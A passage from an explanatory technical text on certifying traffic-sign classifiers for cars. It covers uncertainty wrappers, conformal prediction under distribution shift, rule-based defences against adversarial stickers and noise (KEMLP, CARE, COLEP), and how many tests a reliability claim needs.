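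If the group for dry weather and sharp images contains 1,000 calibration images and no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.69% with 99.9% confidence, using the same equation as for the reject option. A group for heavy rain with 60 errors in 1,000 images would have a limit of almost 9%. If the scope check gives a 0.5% probability that the car is outside Germany, adding this to the 0.69% gives a cautious total of about 1.2%. The rest of the car's software can then check whether this is low enough for the car's next action.

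The 99.9% confidence applies to each group separately, so in a tree with 20 groups, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 2%.

Engineers can read such a tree and spot a question that makes no sense. However, the limit jumps at the boundaries between groups. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose uncertainty estimate could change abruptly between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the images would be almost identical. They tested five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All five softened the jumps, and random forests, which average the results of many trees, gave the most promising estimates. But the alternatives are harder to interpret and take more computation. An average over several groups is also not the binomial limit of any one group, so the developers would have to justify it separately.

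### Combining successive frames

A car usually photographs a sign many times as it approaches. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a wrapper that uses this series of images. They took 1,307 series from GTSRB's training images and used 522 to train the CNN and the decision tree, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. Because GTSRB doesn't record the weather, they added nine simulated disturbances, including rain, darkness, dirt on the lens and motion blur. For calibration and testing, they gave each series 28 realistic combinations of these disturbances, based on weather records and street locations.

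The researchers used ten successive images from each series. The CNN alone misclassified 7.89% of them. A majority vote over all frames seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and 3.69% at the tenth frame. Part of the improvement by the tenth frame comes from the sign appearing larger as the car approaches. The vote has no effect in the first two frames because the newer answer wins a tie.

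The new wrapper first estimates the uncertainty of each frame. It then passes the decision tree four further factors:

- the share of frames that agree with the majority answer
- the number of frames so far
- the number of different answers
- the total certainty of the frames that agree with the majority

Using only the agreement and the total certainty gave equally good estimates. The wrapper's lowest limit on the error rate was 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence, and it applied to 65.9% of the cases. This limit was less than half that of a wrapper for single frames and applied to almost twice as many cases.

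Groß and colleagues also used the Brier score to compare the tree with simple ways of combining the frames' uncertainties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| How the wrapper combines the uncertainties | Brier score | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them | 0.0490 | Strongly overconfident |
| Uses the lowest | 0.0481 | Slightly overconfident |
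| Uses the highest | 0.0588 | Too cautious |
| Decision tree with the four factors | 0.0356 | No measured overconfidence |

Multiplying the error probabilities of successive frames fails because the errors, like those of paired networks, aren't independent. Dirt on a sign is still there in the next picture, so the CNN tends to repeat its mistake. If each of ten frames had an error probability of 8%, the product would be about one in 90 billion, but the majority vote was wrong on 3.69% of tenth frames.

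The same dependence weakens the limit of 0.72%. The binomial equation treats every calibration image as a separate trial, but the images show only 392 different series in various simulated conditions. If all images in a series were right or wrong together, there would be only 392 trials, and the upper limit would be about 1.7% even with no errors. The actual errors are less dependent than that, so the justified limit probably lies between the values for fully independent images and fully dependent series.

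The researchers omitted the scope check because all their images came from within the intended conditions. The experiment therefore tests the decision tree but not the wrapper's ability to detect situations outside those conditions. The limit covers errors in all 43 classes together. The developers could calculate a separate limit for images the CNN classifies as stop signs, but this would cover only images wrongly classified as stop signs. It would not cover missed stop signs, because the CNN assigns those to other classes.

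### What happens when conditions change

All these guarantees assume that future images resemble the calibration images. Suppose that a CNN is wrong on 0.5% of daytime images and 5% of night-time images, and that 5% of the calibration images show night scenes. The average error rate is then about 0.7%. If a buyer drives at night half the time, the same CNN's average error rate rises to 2.75%, which would break a 1% limit derived from the calibration data.

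A wrapper can handle this change if darkness is one of its factors. Day and night images are then in different groups, and each group's limit remains valid however often the car drives at night. The limits fail if something changes that none of the factors records, for example if the lens gets scratched or the authorities introduce a new sign design.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that calibrated conformal prediction on ImageNet images and tested it on versions with various disturbances at five levels of severity. The coverage of standard conformal prediction was below its 90% target at every level and declined further as severity increased. A car can't detect this decline while driving because it doesn't have the true labels.

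### Corrections and their assumptions

If developers know how the conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration images. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that weights each image by how much more or less common such images will be. In the day-and-night example, night images rise from 5% to 50% and get a weight of 10, while day images fall from 95% to 50% and get a weight of 0.53. The guarantee then holds for the new mix, provided that the weights are correct and that the same kind of image still belongs to the same class. However, a few heavily weighted images largely determine the threshold. By the usual formula, 999 images with these weights are only about as informative as 190 equally weighted ones.

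Developers often don't know exactly what will change, but the methods in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* only require them to set a maximum size for the change in advance. The methods then raise the threshold to allow for changes up to that size. They kept coverage higher than standard conformal prediction did, but it still declined on severely disturbed images, where the change exceeded the maximum. A larger maximum would help but would also make the prediction sets larger. For a camera, any particular maximum is hard to justify because developers don't know how far images taken in rain or fog will be from the calibration images.

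Another approach recalibrates on new images without labels. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the classifier's predictions on these images as provisional labels, partly randomising them where the classifier is uncertain. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, this reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much the images within each class have changed, and it is weaker the worse the original classifier is. If snow makes a CNN confidently misclassify a stop sign, the sign's provisional label will also be wrong.

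*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) also uses no new labels, but it adapts the network itself. Its system predicts from camera images whether a vehicle will remain safe, and its risk estimates can become unreliable when conditions change. In tests on two simulated tasks and small physical racing cars, adapting the network to the new images kept accuracy high and greatly reduced false positives. To get a guarantee, the developers would have to calibrate the adapted network again, because a conformal threshold applies only to the network that produced the scores used to set it.

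Collecting new labels takes more work but relies on weaker assumptions. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split a small labelled sample from the new conditions into two parts. They use one part to train an audit model, which estimates the probability that the original classifier is right about a given input. Suppose the only classes are "stop" and "not stop", and the CNN answers "stop". If the audit model gives this answer a 70% chance of being right, the system assigns 70% to "stop" and 30% to "not stop". They use the other part of the sample to calibrate these values in the usual way.

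The resulting sets have the promised average coverage under the new conditions, whatever has changed. A poor audit model makes the sets less useful but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. If conditions change again, the guarantee no longer holds, and the developers have to collect another sample. For a car, they would have to label new images after a change of season or country, and the system would have no valid guarantee until they finished.

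Zhou and colleagues also offer a version that groups images by how reliable the audit model expects the CNN to be, then calibrates each group separately. This should help with the hardest images, but the guarantee for the truly difficult ones weakens if the audit model puts images in the wrong group. For example, if 10% of images are truly difficult, the audit model puts 2% of all images in the wrong group, and the target coverage is 99%, the guaranteed coverage for the difficult images drops by about 20 percentage points, to 79%.

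### A limit for a group and the answer for one sign

Even if conditions stay the same, a limit on a group's error rate doesn't apply to each image in the group. Suppose a commuter passes a faded sign every morning, and none of the wrapper's factors measures fading. On a dry day, the wrapper assigns the image of the sign to the group with a limit of 0.69%. This limit can be correct for the group even if the CNN misreads that sign every morning.

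Ding and colleagues point out that the correct class of a clear image is fixed. The CNN's answer to a photograph of a stop sign is therefore either right or wrong. The 0.69% limit applies to the CNN's error rate across the group to which the wrapper assigned the photograph. A different tree might put the same photograph in a group for small, distant signs with a limit of 5%, and both limits could be correct.

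With smaller groups, the limit better reflects the risk of error for an individual image, but each group has fewer calibration images. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 per group. With 200 images, the limit can't be below 3.4% at 99.9% confidence, even if the CNN classified them all correctly. Angelopoulos and Bates state that no method can guarantee a chosen coverage for every possible input without further assumptions.

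Baumann and Schön (2024), in *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, object that existing error bounds for classifiers typically apply only to the average over all inputs. They derive bounds for individual inputs, using a classifier that compares each new image with stored examples. The bounds are meant to be tight where there are many similar examples and loose where there are few. They tested this on a robot that balances a pendulum and uses a camera to identify the weight attached to it. If the robot can't identify the weight confidently enough from the image, it moves the pendulum with a controller that is safe for every weight and identifies the weight from the motion. A car has no comparable experiment to find out whether an unclear sign is a stop sign.

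## Combining the network with logical rules about signs

People can recognise a stop sign by its outline, its colour or the word on it, so if a branch hides one of these, they can still use the others. The octagon veto relies only on the outline, so the system rejects a sign that fails the shape check even if the word STOP is legible. Weighted logical rules combine several such features, and each feature counts for or against the CNN's answer according to its weight.

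*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind called KEMLP. It uses a CNN to classify the whole sign and detectors to find single features, such as an octagonal border or the digits 50. Explicit rules connect these features to sign classes.

### Rules that lower or raise the score

A preventive rule specifies a feature that a sign must have, for example "if this is a stop sign, it is octagonal". If no octagon is found, that is evidence that the sign is not a stop sign. A permissive rule specifies a feature that is sufficient to identify a sign, for example "if this sign bears the word STOP, it is a stop sign".

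Let o be 1 for the answer "stop" and 0 for "not stop", and let c be the CNN's answer. The permissive detectors report p₁, p₂ and so on, and the preventive ones q₁, q₂ and so on, again as 1 or 0. The probability of each answer is proportional to

exp( b(o) + w·T(o = c) + Σᵢ uᵢ·T(pᵢ ⇒ o) + Σⱼ vⱼ·T(o ⇒ qⱼ) )

T is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A statement "A ⇒ B" is false only when A is 1 and B is 0. The weights are w, u and v, and b is a bias that can favour one answer from the start. The system calculates this value for both answers and scales the results so they add up to 1.

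Suppose the bias is zero, the CNN reports "stop" with a weight of 2, and the octagon detector, with a weight of 3, finds no octagon. The answer "stop" agrees with the CNN but breaks the rule, so its total is 2. The answer "not stop" contradicts the CNN but satisfies the rule, so its total is 3. The probability of "stop" is

e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27

If the detector finds an octagon, both answers satisfy the rule. The totals are 5 and 3, and the probability is 0.88, the same as for the CNN alone. With zero bias, a preventive rule can therefore lower the probability of "stop" but never raise it. A permissive rule does the opposite. The table also includes a permissive rule for the word STOP, with the same weight of 3.

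| CNN's answer | Octagon found | Word STOP found | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | No | 88% |
| Stop | No | No | 27% |
| Stop | No | Yes | 88% |
| Not stop | Yes | Yes | 73% |
| Not stop | Yes | No | 12% |

In the fourth row, the system recognises a stop sign that the CNN missed, which a veto can't do.

Raising the octagon rule's weight from 3 to 10 lowers the 27% in the second row to 0.03%. As the weight grows without limit, the probability approaches zero whenever the octagon is missing, whatever the CNN and the other detectors output. In this limit, the preventive rule becomes the veto that Doran and Veljanovska use.

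If the rule has a finite weight, enough evidence for a stop sign can outweigh a missing octagon, as in the third row. This helps the system recognize a stop sign with one corner hidden by a branch. But the designer can no longer guarantee that the system never reports a stop sign without an octagon, and someone could exploit this by writing STOP on a round sign.

### From error rates to weights

KEMLP learns its weights from labelled images by choosing the values that make the correct labels most probable. If the CNN and the detectors make errors independently, the best weights follow directly from their error rates. Take the octagon test assumed earlier, which rejects 5% of stop signs and accepts 2% of other outlines. Its weight is

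v = ln( (0.95 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.02) ) ≈ 6.8

A CNN that is wrong on 1% of stop signs and 1% of other signs gets a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. If there is one stop sign for every 20 others, the best bias is about 0.9 in favour of "stop". When the CNN reports a stop sign, the probability that the sign is a stop sign is then 99.6% if there is an octagon and 20% if there isn't.

Gürel and colleagues added training examples in which they randomly flipped the CNN's answer, to imitate successful attacks. Their CNN was almost perfect on ordinary photographs, so training on these alone would have given it such a large weight that the rules had no effect. The more flipped examples they add, the more the system relies on the detectors.

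The researchers tried eleven proportions of such examples, from 0% to 100%, and reported the best results, which came from 40% for stickers, 80% for changes of limited size to every pixel, and 20% for fog and similar disturbances. These results are somewhat optimistic because a car can't adjust its weights to an attack it hasn't encountered yet. The researchers also tested a fixed proportion of 50% on 46 kinds of attack and disturbance, and found consistent improvements there too.

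### How many detectors the theorem needs

Gürel and colleagues prove that a certain condition guarantees that the rules improve on the CNN. They measure accuracy as a weighted average over ordinary and attacked images. Let a be the CNN's average accuracy, and suppose the system has n permissive and n preventive detectors.

For stop signs, the calculation starts with the CNN's accuracy minus one half. It adds the rate at which each permissive detector finds its feature, subtracts the rate at which each preventive detector wrongly reports its feature missing, and divides the total by n + 1. For other signs, it adds the rates at which the preventive detectors correctly report a missing feature and subtracts the false reports of the permissive ones. Let γ be the smaller of the two results. KEMLP is more accurate than the CNN alone if, for both ordinary and attacked images,

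γ > √( 4 ln(1/(1 − a)) / (n + 1) )

This condition is demanding. Suppose that half the images are attacked, and that the CNN classifies every ordinary image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, so a is 0.5. Even perfect detectors then meet the condition only if there are at least five of each kind. In the researchers' experiment, each class of sign has only one rule of each kind, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The rules can still help, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

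A related result shows what many detectors could achieve. If each responds correctly in a share α of cases and falsely in a share ε, KEMLP's accuracy in the same half-attacked example is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, ten mediocre detectors of each kind would guarantee an accuracy of 99.9%.

Both results assume that the CNN and the detectors make errors independently, given the true class and whether the image is attacked. Under this assumption, the tenth detector adds as much new information as the first. If the CNN and detectors share errors, as paired image networks do, the accuracy levels off well before 99.9%.

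### Tests with stickers, noise and fog

The experiment used 12 of GTSRB's 43 classes, chosen because they are common and look different from one another. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels. GrabCut, a conventional program, separated the sign from the background, and further steps isolated the sign's border and the outlines of the symbols inside it. Small CNNs then searched these parts for features.

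The rules are explicit, but nobody has verified their inputs. The label "octagon" comes from a CNN with the same basic architecture as the main one, and an engineer can't work out in advance which outlines it will classify as octagons. A designer could use a programmed octagon test instead, but would first have to measure its error rates.

For the stop sign, both rules concern the octagon, since no other class has that shape. One CNN learned to avoid reporting an octagon where there is none, and another learned to avoid missing one. Both examine the same border pixels, so if GrabCut cuts off a corner of the sign, the damage affects both and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

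The table shows the results for a CNN without any special training against attacks.

| Test images | Correct, CNN alone | Correct, with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Stop signs with stickers | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| Every pixel value changed by up to 4 levels out of 255 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Changed by up to 16 levels | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Changed by up to 32 levels | 3.6% | 26.1% |
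| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Altered contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Altered brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |

Rules helped most on signs with stickers, where they raised the number of correct answers from 2 to 35 out of 40. The researchers pasted the stickers onto the photographs digitally, so the result doesn't account for changes in lighting or viewing angle. Training also helped, as a CNN trained on images with small hostile patches classified 90% of these signs correctly without rules and 100% with them.

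On unaltered images, the rules raised the CNN's errors from about 24 to 67 among 3,888 test images. For changes of up to 4 levels, the rules improve overall accuracy only if more than about one image in 17 has been attacked. Few cars are likely to face attacks that often. The gains under altered contrast and brightness matter more for everyday driving, although the gain in fog was only 1.9 percentage points.

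The attacks in the table also targeted only the main CNN. Parts of the system, such as GrabCut, have no gradients, which attackers normally use to calculate the most harmful change to each pixel. The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the whole system and attacked that. But a change designed for a substitute is often less effective against the original, so this test doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by targeting the octagon detectors directly.

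### Proving limits for the detectors and the rules

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, had already divided such a proof into two parts. The first part bounds how much a small change to the image can change each detector's output, and the second uses those bounds to work out how much the final answer can change.

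For the first part, they use randomized smoothing, which averages a detector's output over many noisy copies of the image. Let g be this average, σ the standard deviation of the noise and d the Euclidean length of the change to the image. The average for the changed image then lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − d/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + d/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the earlier formula for smoothing, and Φ reverses it.

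The second part is harder because, to calculate the probability of "stop", the system has to consider every combination of true and false statements about the sign. Twenty statements have about a million combinations, and sixty have more than 10¹⁸. Yang and colleagues prove that checking whether small changes in the detectors' outputs can change the probability by more than a given amount is at least as hard as calculating the probability itself. No fast method is known for either problem for rules in general.

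If the rules are simple enough for an exact calculation, the researchers can still derive limits. The probability of "stop" is the total weight of all combinations that include "stop" divided by the total weight of all combinations. For an upper limit, they make the numerator as large as possible and the denominator as small as possible. These two extremes may require different detector outputs, so the limit is safe but can be higher than necessary. Adding adjustable terms that link the two calculations brings it closer to the true maximum.

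The researchers tested the method on photographs of primates, with rules about which species belong to which group. More than 50% of the answers had a certificate even when an attacker could influence half of the detectors with changes of length 0.5. Limiting the attack to half of the detectors is a convenient assumption for a camera image, since every detector sees the same altered pixels. The researchers also tested attacks on all detectors, and report that the system with rules still had a larger share of certified answers than a single network.

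*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids the large number of combinations by training another neural network to approximate the calculation. The approximation takes time that grows only in proportion to the number of rules. *CARE* then treats the whole system as a single classifier and applies randomized smoothing to it.

| Task | Length of permitted change | Certified and correct, best earlier method | Certified and correct, CARE |
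|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs from GTSRB | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| 50 kinds of animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Words made of letter images | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |

Rules help most in the word task, where the system knows the possible words and can correct a misread letter from its neighbours. The traffic-sign network had less to gain because it started at 83.3% and because knowing that a sign is round doesn't help distinguish a speed limit of 50 from one of 80.

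The approximation doesn't invalidate CARE's certificates, because they apply to whatever the complete system computes. But they establish only that the answer stays the same, not that it is consistent with the rules. A trained network now combines the rules, so an engineer can read them but can't be sure the system applies them correctly.

### Passing a range of probabilities through a rule

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) uses logical rules to strengthen conformal prediction. Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee normally fails if someone alters the new image, but COLEP restores it for changes up to a stated size.

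Its detectors output probabilities instead of a yes or no. A probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications, combines these probabilities with the rules. It multiplies the weight of every combination that satisfies a rule by eʷ, where w is the rule's weight, and adds up the weights of the combinations that include "stop".

In the paper's example, an attacker alters a speed limit sign so that the CNN gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, but the octagon detector correctly reports 0. The combination "stop, no octagon" breaks the rule and keeps its weight of 0.9. The combination "not stop, no octagon" satisfies it and gets 0.1 × eʷ. The corrected probability of "stop" is therefore

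0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1eʷ)

In their experiments, Kang and colleagues set every rule's weight, w, to 1.5, which gives 0.67. At this weight, the rule weakens the wrong answer but doesn't reverse it. Reversing it would require w to exceed 2.2.

The certificate requires the same calculation for a range of probabilities. Suppose the camera photographs a round sign, and the smoothed outputs are 40% for "stop" and 4% for "octagon". Kang and colleagues set the length of the permitted change to half the standard deviation of the noise (d/σ = 0.5). An attacker can then raise "stop" to at most 60% and "octagon" to at most 11%.

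With a single preventive rule, the corrected probability rises whenever either input rises, so the worst case combines both maximum values. The corrected probability is then

0.60 × (0.11 × e¹·⁵ + 0.89) / (0.60 × (0.11 × e¹·⁵ + 0.89) + 0.40 × e¹·⁵) ≈ 0.31

The rule lowers the worst case from 60% to 31%. The true figure may be lower still, because the change that most misleads the CNN may not be the one that most misleads the octagon detector.

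The same rule does slightly reduce the probability for real stop signs. If the smoothed outputs are 90% for "stop" and 95% for "octagon", an attacker can lower them to 78% and 87%. The corrected probability is then at least 76%, compared with 78% without the rule. Permissive rules can compensate for this loss.

For traffic signs, COLEP has 28 rules in three circuits, one each for shape, border colour and content, and it averages the circuits' results, so no single rule can veto a class. Suppose the three circuits count equally and the CNN gives "stop" a probability of 90%. If the octagon rule had an infinite weight and reduced the shape circuit's result to zero, while the other two circuits left the 90% unchanged, the average would still be 60%.

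### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Conformal prediction normally sets its threshold from the scores of the unaltered calibration images. COLEP instead uses the highest score that any permitted change to each image could produce. If an attacker alters a new image within the permitted limit, its score can't exceed the worst case for that image, so the prediction set still contains the correct class with the guaranteed probability.

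COLEP can also keep the usual threshold and calculate a minimum coverage that is guaranteed under attack. In tests with three limits on the size of the attack's change to the image, this minimum was always higher than that of RSCP, an earlier method that uses smoothing but no rules. The advantage was largest at the highest limit.

Kang and colleagues also attacked both methods with changes of up to 0.25 in length. The table gives the results of a combination of four attack programs at a target coverage of 90%.

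| Task | RSCP: coverage | RSCP: classes per set | COLEP: coverage | COLEP: classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 12 classes | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
| Small pictures, 10 classes | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| Animals, 50 classes | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

Both methods exceeded the target. COLEP's sets were smaller by 10% for traffic signs, 28% for small pictures and 24% for animals. A set of two traffic signs is still hard for a car to act on, especially if they are "stop" and "yield".

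The traffic-sign figures need checking. Another table in the paper lists identical coverage and set sizes for a different, simpler attack. Two attacks are unlikely to produce the same results for both methods, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other by mistake.

Attackers who know the rules are less of a concern here than for KEMLP. The simpler attack targeted the main CNN and all the detectors together, and the proof covers every change within the limit, however the attacker finds it. But the limit is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, it is about one grey level per pixel value. A visible sticker exceeds it, as with the earlier smoothing certificate.

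The rules add little computing time. One pass through the system took 13.5 milliseconds, compared with 13.2 for a standard network. But to certify coverage, the researchers evaluated 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would take more than 22 minutes at that speed if processed one at a time. In the paper's simple circuit, each additional detector also doubles the number of combinations.

Kang and colleagues found that, of the three groups of traffic-sign rules, those about border colour improved the guaranteed coverage most. They explain that networks learn to recognise colours more easily than shapes. Using all three groups together worked better than using any one alone. A designer who adds only an octagon detector may therefore miss much of the benefit, although colour is less dependable at night or on a faded sign.

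The quality of the rules matters as much as the quality of the detectors. The paper gives "speed limit signs are square" as an example of a shape rule for GTSRB, but the German signs in that dataset are round. The mistake may be only in the text, not in the program the researchers ran. If it were in the program, a reliable shape detector would cause the system to treat genuine speed limit signs as suspect. An engineer can find such a mistake by reading the 28 rules, but not by reading the weights of a CNN.

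## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Engineers can tell whether the rules are correct by reading them, but to find out how often the complete classifier will miss a stop sign, they have to test it on signs it has never seen. The lower the failure rate they want to claim, the more signs they need, and they could never collect enough to support the lowest rates in the safety standards.

### Three divided by the failure rate

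The equation behind the error limits for the reject option also shows how long a test without failures must be. If a classifier misses each stop sign with probability p, independently of the others, it recognises n signs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. At 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9. One failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7.

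| Failure rate to support | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The developers have to choose the number of tests in advance. If they add more tests after every miss until the figures look good, their confidence is lower than 95%.

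A classifier that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 95% chance of missing at least one of 30,000 signs and so failing such a test. It would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target to have a 90% chance of passing.

### What a perfect score on GTSRB supports

Suppose that 270 of GTSRB's 12,630 test images show stop signs and a CNN recognises them all. If the images are independent tests, the upper limit on its rate of missed signs is 3/270, or about 1.1%. SIL 2 permits at most 1% for a function that is needed only occasionally, so even a perfect score on these images narrowly fails to show that the CNN meets SIL 2.

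It is much harder to show that a classifier meets the limits for frequent use, which apply to most cars. If a car encounters ten stop signs an hour and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, SIL 1 permits one miss in a million signs. To show that the classifier meets this limit, the developers would need to test it on three million signs without a miss.

However, the images are not independent, because there are 30 of each sign, so 270 images would show only nine signs. If the classifier gets the images of each sign either all right or all wrong, the test consists of nine trials, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or 28%.

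Between these extremes, developers can estimate an effective number of tests. For n images in series of m, with a correlation ρ between the errors on any two images in a series, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation within a series | Effective number of tests | Upper limit on missed signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16% |
| 1 | 9 | 28% |

The formula comes from the uncertainty of an average, so the limits in the two middle rows are approximate. A perfect score also makes it impossible to estimate ρ, because there are no errors to correlate. The cautious choice is to count signs instead of images. Taking more pictures of each sign helps little, because the effective number of images cannot exceed the number of signs divided by ρ, which is 90 for nine signs and a ρ of 0.1.

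A car only needs to recognise a sign early enough to stop, not in every frame. Developers can therefore count each approach to a sign as one test, which the system fails if it hasn't reported the sign by the time the car must brake.

Correlation between errors in different frames makes the car more likely to miss a sign completely, but less likely to make a false report because of a single wrong frame. Suppose an approach has 30 frames and the CNN is wrong on 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, the CNN practically never misses the sign in all 30 frames, but it gets at least one frame wrong in 26% of approaches. If all the frames are right or wrong together, both happen in 1% of approaches.

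### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

The most dangerous aircraft failures have far lower limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

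Software has a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and either meets its specification or doesn't. Butler and Finelli point out that its faults are there from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive at random. The same is true of a CNN, since traffic and weather determine when it receives an image that it misreads.

Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli examine an experiment in which one program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

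Even the trend is doubtful for a CNN, because retraining it on the images it misclassified can change every weight, and the new network may fail on images that the old one classified correctly. So tests of the old network are only indirect evidence about the new one.

The argument is weaker for a system that receives few inputs and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They add that such systems usually aren't real-time. A stop-sign recogniser is somewhere in between, because it processes many images per second but meets only a few signs per hour. At a tenth of a second per sign, a computer could process the three million signs for SIL 1 in three and a half days.

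Recording those signs would take much longer. If each car passed ten signs an hour, 100 cars would have to drive around the clock for 125 days, and people would have to find the signs that the CNN missed. SIL 3 permits a hundredth as many failures, so the same cars would need 34 years. They would also pass many of the same signs repeatedly, and a second pass in similar light adds little evidence.

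In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that the reliability levels developers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### Starting from earlier evidence

Developers can reply that they rarely begin testing without any evidence. They may have tested an earlier version, run the network in a simulator or operated a similar system for years. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with new tests. The developers first assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities, called the prior, with the test results.

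Suppose that earlier evidence leaves only two possibilities. The classifier misses one sign in 100,000, which the developers consider 90% probable, or one in 1,000. After n tests without a failure, the probability of the higher rate is

0.1 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ)

After about 750 tests, the developers can claim with 95% probability that the classifier meets a target of one in 10,000. Without the prior, they would need 30,000 tests.

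Most of this saving comes from the developers' choice of possible failure rates. If the higher rate is one in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, it takes about 3,900 tests to reach 95%. If the developers keep the original rates but start by treating them as equally probable, it takes about 3,000. If they treat all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the Bayesian limit is almost exactly 3/n again.

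This reply adds the assumption that the earlier evidence applies to the present system. It may not, because a simulator may omit worn paint and an earlier version had different weights. Developers can check a prior based on that evidence against new tests when the target failure rate is one in 10,000, but not when it is extremely low. Suppose they can't decide between one failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. A test of 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, would have a 99.9% chance of passing without a failure in the first case and a 99.99% chance in the second, so passing it would leave the prior practically unchanged.

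### Dividing the claim among components

Developers can also test the components separately and combine the results. Suppose the car reacts when either the CNN or a shape detector reports a stop sign. If each misses at most 1% of signs and their errors are independent, they both miss the same sign at most once in 10,000. Testing both on the same 300 signs could support these 1% limits, whereas testing the complete system directly would take 30,000 signs. Each limit has 95% confidence, so developers can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

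This reply also assumes that failures are independent, which did not hold for the paired networks or for the student programs in the earlier experiments. Butler and Finelli show how much this assumption matters with an example of three programs that each fail on one input in a million, run once per second and take a majority vote. If their failures are independent, the probability that the system fails within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1%.

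Testing may not expose the mistake. In another of their examples, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. In 100 years of testing, the developers would probably see no joint failure. They might then conclude that the programs fail independently, although joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as they assume.

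Butler and Finelli accept that physical faults are independent in hardware with separate housings and power supplies, but they don't accept this for design errors. They find that developers have to measure the joint failure rate from design errors directly, which takes as many tests as before.

A proof about one component can remove the need to multiply the components' error rates. Bansal and colleagues proved that their LiDAR program detects an obstacle under stated conditions. A system that brakes whenever the program detects an obstacle can therefore miss one only when those conditions don't hold, regardless of when the CNN makes errors. If exceptions such as thick fog occur on one approach in 10,000, at most one approach in 10,000 is unprotected. The developers still have to measure how often the exceptions occur and show that the program and its hardware match the proof, but they no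 longer need to know how the CNN's errors relate to the program's.

The conventional component has to be simple for this to work. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler write that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if its model has few interacting components and their failures affect each other in simple ways.

### From a hazard analysis to a runway detector

An aircraft example shows where a target of one in 10,000 can come from. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a CNN that finds the corners of a runway in camera images. Conventional programs track these corners from frame to frame and calculate the aircraft's position. A health monitor checks the results for problems such as corners that form an implausible shape or a sudden jump in position.

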